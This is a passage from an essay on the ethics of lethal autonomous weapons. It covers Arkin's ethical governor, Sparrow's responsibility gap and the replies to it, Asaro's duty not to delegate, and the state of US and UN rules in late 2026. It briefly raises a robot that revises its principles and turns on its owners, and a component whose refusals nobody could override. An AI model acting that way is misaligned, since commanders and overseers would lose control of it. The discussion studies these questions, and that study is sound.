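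Their conclusion is about reliability, so it also gives reason to doubt a robot that passes every test. For weapons, moral standing may be the more troubling concern. A robot that could act for the right reasons might also have interests of its own, and an army that built thousands of these robots to fight would have to explain why this was better than conscripting people.

Madock describes a similar "utility-permissibility paradox", which starts from the demand that someone be responsible for what a weapon does. A machine could bear that responsibility only if it had human-level moral reasoning, and it would then deserve full moral consideration. But armies want robots largely because they can send them into danger without giving them that consideration. Madock concludes that a machine that was permissible to use would be no more useful than a human soldier. This overstates the loss, since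 such a machine might still react faster or see better than a person. But it would be a poor replacement for soldiers if the aim was to send something nobody minds losing. Bellaby's dilemma starts instead from the danger that a machine free to revise its principles would turn on its owners.

### What a component can add

If morality requires acting on reasons, an ethical governor can filter a robot's behaviour without making the robot ethical. Skerker and colleagues give the example of a little boy who refrains from hitting his brother because he fears the consequences. His parents may praise him for obedience, but he hasn't shown moral maturity. The governor similarly restrains the robot, though the robot doesn't feel fear.

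A more intelligent governor would not solve this, because it would still only allow or forbid attacks that begin in a separate controller. If a conscientious officer stood beside the racist soldier and approved or forbade every shot, the officer could have excellent reasons for each decision and stop every unlawful shot, but the soldier would still fire out of hatred. In the same way, a governor with a fully human mind could have good reasons for allowing an attack, but the controller that began it would have none. Arkin's requirement that a written obligation must cover every attack helps a little, since each shot then serves a purpose, but that purpose belongs to the humans who chose it.

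A machine can follow rules without having reasons, so its lack of reasons doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants it to follow rules. But a seller who offers a robot with a conscience is claiming much more than any filter can provide. The argument from reasons counts against Arkin's robot equally with or without its governor. If the governor works, it still counts in the robot's favor, because it reduces the number of people the robot wrongly kills.

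## Delegating the decision to kill and answering for it

An army can delegate a task, a decision or responsibility, and people often confuse the three when they argue about autonomous weapons. Delegating a *task* means having someone else carry out a choice you have already made, as a guided missile does when it flies to the building an officer picked. Delegating a *decision* means letting someone else settle what to do, within limits, as an officer does when she sends a drone over a valley to find and destroy any tank of a certain model. Delegating *responsibility* means that the other party answers for what happens and you answer for less. A hospital that hires a qualified surgeon delegates all three. She operates, decides where to cut, and answers for any carelessness, while the hospital answers mainly for having hired her.

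A person who delegates a decision may still be responsible for it. A ship's captain who goes to bed leaves the officer of the watch to steer, but the navy will usually still hold the captain to account if the ship runs aground. Some things that make decisions also can't take responsibility for them. A thermostat decides, in a thin sense, when to run the boiler, but a householder can't blame it if the pipes burst.

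Arkin's governor takes over checking each proposed attack against the stored rules and deciding whether it goes ahead. Another part of the robot chooses the target, so humans give up that decision with or without a governor. The governor takes on no responsibility, and Arkin doesn't intend it to. His responsibility advisor requires a named operator to accept responsibility before the mission. A seller can therefore truthfully tell an army that a person remains responsible, but it is less clear that anyone could fairly blame that person for an attack they neither chose nor foresaw.

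### Whether robots would break the law less often

The main argument for handing over the decision is that soldiers sometimes make it very badly. Arkin's best-known evidence is the 2006 Army survey of troops in Iraq, by a group called Mental Health Advisory Team IV. The team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, mainly in ground combat units. Besides the question about dignity and respect, it asked about attitudes, conduct and willingness to report others:

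| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture is acceptable if it will save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| I would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| I have damaged or destroyed Iraqi property unnecessarily | 9% | 12% |
| I have hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 4% | 7% |
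| I have faced ethical situations in which I didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The one-in-ten figure Arkin quotes for mistreatment includes both blows and needless damage to property. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels. This finding helps his argument most, because a robot has no anger.

But the survey did not measure how often troops killed people unlawfully, which we would need to know to compare them with armed robots. It also counted the troops who had ever committed a given act, not the share of encounters in which they did so. And a robot that attacks from the air would replace a pilot or a gunner, whose failings may be very different from those of an infantryman who kicks someone at a checkpoint.

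Suppose that a share s of soldiers' wrongful killings comes from anger, fear or revenge, and the rest from honest mistakes. A robot eliminates the first kind but makes m times as many mistakes. It kills fewer people wrongly only if

m × (1 − s) < 1, which is the same as m < 1 / (1 − s).

If a fifth of wrongful killings come from anger, fear or revenge, the robot does better as long as it makes less than 25% more mistakes than soldiers do. If the share is four fifths, the robot could make almost five times as many mistakes as soldiers and still do better. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of that share, and the survey doesn't provide one.

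A trial that could support Arkin's claim would give soldiers and robots the same missions and count both their unlawful attacks and the lawful targets they missed. Investigators on the ground would establish who had died without knowing whether a soldier or a robot had fired. The trial would also need a third group, soldiers whose weapons have an ethical governor, because a governor can block fire near a hospital just as well when a person picks the target. If these soldiers did as well as robots with governors, any improvement over the other soldiers would be due to the governor, and lethal autonomy would have added nothing.

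If soldiers made an unlawful attack in one encounter in 1,000 and robots in one in 2,000, a trial comparing them would need about 47,000 encounters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a simulation could provide that many. But soldiers in a simulation know that nobody can hurt them, so they would probably seem calmer and more lawful than they are in war.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

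Even if robots committed fewer crimes, some people think an army could not accept crimes for which nobody answers. Sparrow made this argument in "Killer Robots" (2007), well before his work on respect. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. It had reasons, but none that could justify the attack. If a human had done it, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, set out how Sparrow rules out each possible defendant:

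- *The programmer.* Engineers designed the weapon to learn from experience and to adapt in ways that nobody scripted. The better they succeed, the less they can predict or control what it does, so they are not responsible for it.
- *The commander.* An officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for where the shells fall. An autonomous weapon is more like a subordinate. She answers for what happens when it follows her orders, but not for what it does against them.
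- *The machine.* It makes sense to hold something responsible only if we can praise, blame, reward or punish it. Punishment needs desires to frustrate or a capacity to suffer. A robot that had these would probably be a full moral agent, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would save nothing morally.

Sparrow adds that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so an army may not use a weapon that will regularly kill people without anyone being responsible. Andreas Matthias had already used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for the actions of learning machines in general. Sparrow's gap is narrower and exists only in a grey area, where a machine is too autonomous for the people behind it to be blamed but not autonomous enough to be blamed itself. He thinks child soldiers are in this grey area too.

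The step about the commander is the weakest. It treats a wrongful attack as disobedience that surprises her, but a commander who has read the test results knows roughly how often the robot mistakes a civilian for a fighter. She can therefore expect some civilians to die, even if she can't tell which ones. International law already makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known and did nothing. That rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, so lawyers would have to adapt it for robots, but its principle fits her case well.

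### Simpson and Müller's reply

Simpson and Müller accept that the responsibility gap exists in ordinary life. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in England. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. But war is different because someone arms the killer. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is responsible for the killings by the children he and his lieutenants abducted and armed. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner driver take a car out alone, even if he can almost drive.

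That answers Sparrow when an army was reckless to send the robot. For an army that tested its robot carefully, Simpson and Müller borrow the engineering idea of a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability a system ought to have. It depends on the system's value, the cost of making it safer, the harm its failure would do and who would suffer it. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

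Governments would set the tolerance level for robots, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the robots only in approved conditions. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the deaths that followed. If everyone did their part and a robot still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller call this a *blameworthiness gap* and argue that it can be acceptable. Someone may still be responsible even when nobody is to blame. A company that sells a malaria drug knowing that it will make a few patients hallucinate may owe those patients compensation, even though it was right to sell the drug. An army could likewise owe compensation to the family of a civilian killed by its robot.

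They accept the gap only under two conditions. Let r₁ be the risk that a civilian on the enemy side will die unjustly when only humans fight, and r₂ the risk when the force includes robots. Then

r₂ < r₁, and r₂ must be as low as the technology allows.

They compare the robots to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger, since it might burst, but the villagers are still better off if a burst is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

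Simpson and Müller also care about how the risk is spread, since they don't think that benefits to some people can justify sacrificing others. They start from a population of 20 million in which each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are likely, and compare several policies:

| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
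| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it is objectionable because it raises a million people's risk of death fivefold. Policy G makes everyone safer, though not equally. Simpson and Müller think robots would resemble G, since the army's own soldiers would be out of danger and enemy civilians would be safer.

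But robots could resemble F if they treated some civilians worse than others. Suppose a district has 100,000 civilians, including 5,000 herdsmen who carry rifles. Soldiers would kill one in 1,000 of each group, or 100 people in total. Robots would kill one in 5,000 of the unarmed civilians but one in 200 of the herdsmen, because they mistake rifles for a sign of hostility. That makes 19 plus 25 deaths, or 44 in total, so on average r₂ is well below r₁. But the herdsmen are five times as likely to die as they would be with soldiers. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, nobody could justify this to the herdsmen. The test should therefore apply separately to every group that the robot might treat differently, which would make it much harder to pass.

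They don't claim that meeting both conditions would settle the matter. Robots might, for instance, make it too easy for governments to start wars. They conclude that governments should regulate these weapons rather than ban them.

Few people conclude that armies may not use soldiers, even though soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes for which nobody is to blame. This is a difficulty for anyone who agrees with Sparrow and thinks a blameworthiness gap is enough to rule out the robots. Sparrow's demand is more convincing for atrocities such as the bombing of the surrendering column, because when a soldier does that, we can ask him why and put him on trial.

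### Deputing a soldier

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, sees little that is philosophically new in delegating decisions to autonomous weapons. He compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case, people appoint an agent they don't directly control to act for them, and law and morality have long regulated such arrangements. The main exception he allows is that the limits of the technology at a given time affect whether using a robot this way is responsible at all.

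MacIntosh argues that a robot doesn't need to be competent in every part of morality, because people aren't either. Police officers decide whom to arrest, judges decide guilt, and neither has to be able to do the other's job. We also keep courts even though they occasionally convict innocent people. So a robot should be acceptable if it does its own job at least as well as humans do. He adds that programmers can work without time pressure, with colleagues and interest groups checking for bias, whereas soldiers decide under fire.

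MacIntosh gives the example of a government that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use any weapons it gave them to take revenge on the other side. Sending its own robots might be more just, since they have no grudge. It would also make the government more clearly answerable for what the weapons did, which supports his argument.

But deploying a robot differs from deputing a soldier in who can be held responsible when something goes wrong. A private who shoots a prisoner can face a court martial, so the officer who deputed him passed on part of the responsibility along with the job. A robot can't be tried or take on any responsibility, so the officer who deploys it should answer for more of what it does than she would for a human subordinate. MacIntosh's comparison therefore supports using robots only if armies hold commanders to a stricter standard than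 they do now.

### Punishing the robot

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, offers a way to fill the gap by holding the robot itself responsible. If engineers could build a robot that understood moral criticism and changed its behaviour in response, people would have a reason to blame it, and perhaps to punish it, when it did wrong.

This could correct behavior better than punishing people does. A prison sentence may not deter other soldiers, but engineers can copy a correction to every robot of the same model overnight. Arkin's ethical adaptor already does something that looks like punishment when it switches off a robot's weapons after unexpected harm.

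Punishment has other purposes, however. The survivors of the surrendering column would probably want someone to admit that the attack was wrong and to lose something for it. A robot without desires loses nothing when engineers take away its bombs. Publicly dismantling the robot could also satisfy people's anger and let whoever sent it keep their job. So punishing robots may be worth doing to improve their behaviour, but it can't replace putting a human on trial.

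### Whether a governor narrows the gap

Suppose that Arkin's robot, with its governor running, bombs Sparrow's surrendering column. Investigators would have a record of the rules that the governor applied and the assertions it received, which might help them find out who was at fault:

| What went wrong | What the record would contain | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody included a rule protecting soldiers who surrender | No prohibition that covered the case | Whoever approved the rules |
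| The perception system missed the white flags | No assertion that the soldiers had surrendered | The developers, if the system was less reliable than required; the commander, if she used it in unapproved conditions; otherwise perhaps nobody |
| The governor refused and people overrode it | The rules they set aside and, if the robot logs overrides, their names | The people who signed |

The governor narrows the responsibility gap when the fault is in the rules or an override, because it connects the attack to particular people's choices. It helps much less with a perception error, such as a missed surrender, because the record shows only that the robot didn't detect it.

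If an army announces that "the ethical governor approved the attack", the machine sounds like the decider, and the public may not ask who gave the target a military necessity of 5. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a different risk, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Arkin's responsibility advisor could put its operator in that position. An operator might agree that the robot should engage enemy convoys but have no way to check the classifier that then mistakes a line of buses for one. A fairer advisor would also collect signatures from the people who set the confidence thresholds, filled in the table of permitted harm and certified the classifier's accuracy.

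How much the responsibility gap widens depends on which kind of ethical autonomy the component has. Simpson and Müller suggest that Sparrow's gap begins where a system can choose its own ends. A governor with fixed rules can't do that, so its makers and users can't use the gap to excuse themselves. If a component learned its judgements, they would be harder to trace back to anyone, and a component that could revise its principles might fall in Sparrow's grey area. A company that advertises a robot as truly making its own moral judgements therefore strengthens the argument against using it.

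### Asaro's duty not to delegate

Some critics would object to delegating the decision to kill even if someone always answered for the result. Peter Asaro, in a 2012 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, claims that people and states have a duty not to authorize a machine to start using lethal force unless a human has determined, in each case, that the attack is morally and legally legitimate. He thinks the laws of war presuppose human combatants who judge for themselves, much as a trial presupposes a human judge, even if a program could sentence defendants just as accurately.

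A governor can't satisfy this duty, because even with good rules its verdict isn't a human determination. Arkin could reply that humans determine the legitimacy of each attack in advance, when they write the prohibitions and accept the obligations. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as a case. A gunnery officer who shells a wood decides that the barrage is legitimate without considering each man among the trees. If her one decision can cover thirty shells in ten minutes, a decision to send a robot after any tank in a small area within the next hour seems similar. But an officer who sends a robot to patrol a province for a month has determined almost nothing about the people it will encounter.

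So the duty Asaro describes probably permits some autonomous attacks and forbids others, depending on how much one human decision has to cover. The length of the mission, the size of the area and the variety of possible targets would then matter more than whether the robot had a governor.

### The choice not to kill

In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Alex Leveringhaus argues that a human who may lawfully kill an enemy can still decide not to, up to the moment of firing, out of pity or for some reason of her own. An autonomous weapon, once programmed and deployed, will engage the targets that fit its program. Orwell could decide not to shoot only because he held the rifle himself. Unlike Shany and Shereshevsky, who worry that more people will die if harm rises to the legal maximum, Leveringhaus objects to losing this human choice even if the total number of deaths stays the same.

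Engineers could easily imitate the results of mercy. If soldiers spared one lawful target in twenty, a programmer could have the robot spare one in twenty at random. That would save as many enemy soldiers, but the robot would be as likely to spare an officer directing artillery as a terrified conscript. Rules for sparing particular kinds of people would do better, though they would miss cases like Orwell's, and the enemy might learn to exploit them. A machine trained on soldiers' decisions to hold fire could respond to more details of the situation. None of these designs would satisfy Leveringhaus, because no person would be choosing to spare the target at the time.

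Giving a human the power to stop the robot comes closer. Under Arkin's design, one operator can halt an attack, so an operator watching the trench could have spared Orwell's soldier. But Orwell spared the man simply by not firing, whereas the robot would kill him unless the operator noticed him in time and stopped it. She might miss him if she were supervising twenty robots, and she couldn't stop the attack if the radio link were down.

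The freedom to be merciful also allows a soldier to shoot a prisoner, and a defender of robots can fairly say that armies shouldn't accept massacres to preserve it. Armies can avoid this choice by having a human decide whether to fire and a governor that can only block unlawful shots. The human can then still spare people but loses much of the power to murder them. This arrangement has an ethical component but no lethal autonomy.

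### Official rules in December 2026

The Pentagon's directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Department of War's summary of the 2023 edition. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive doesn't require a human to approve each attack. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that human judgement didn't require manual control of the weapon. An officer might satisfy the directive by choosing the mission, the area and the types of target, so it could permit the delegation Asaro objects to.

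It is unclear whether the Secretary of War has issued the updated directive that was due in September 2026. The White House told him to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A component whose refusals nobody could override would be hard to reconcile with that instruction. The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable as AI develops, but the obligations in that passage concern civil liberties, privacy and free speech, not targeting.

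Newer American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish, goes further towards delegation. Bloomberg reporters who reviewed the document described it in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. For the future, it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of warfare may then require completely autonomous systems. It also warns that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use. Describing current practice, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

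In 2019, states meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed guiding principles that require humans to keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) ("The UN discusses regulating AI-based autonomous weapons") reports that the UN still takes this view. The principle rules out holding a governor responsible, but it doesn't specify which human is, so it doesn't answer Sparrow's argument.

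In September 2026, an expert group agreed on elements for a possible international instrument on autonomous weapons, and the convention's review conference considered them in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office had raised concerns beforehand about whether machines could make the complex assessments the law requires. The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In the meantime, the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically forbids letting them decide to kill.

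The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. When it adopted this position in 2021, it objected that such weapons replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. It made no exception for weapons that check their own attacks. Arkin's simulated drone had orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers as well as tanks. Under the Red Cross proposal, its attacks on soldiers would be prohibited even with an ethical governor, the software meant to block unlawful attacks. Its attacks on tanks might be lawful if there were limits on where, how long and in what situations it operated.
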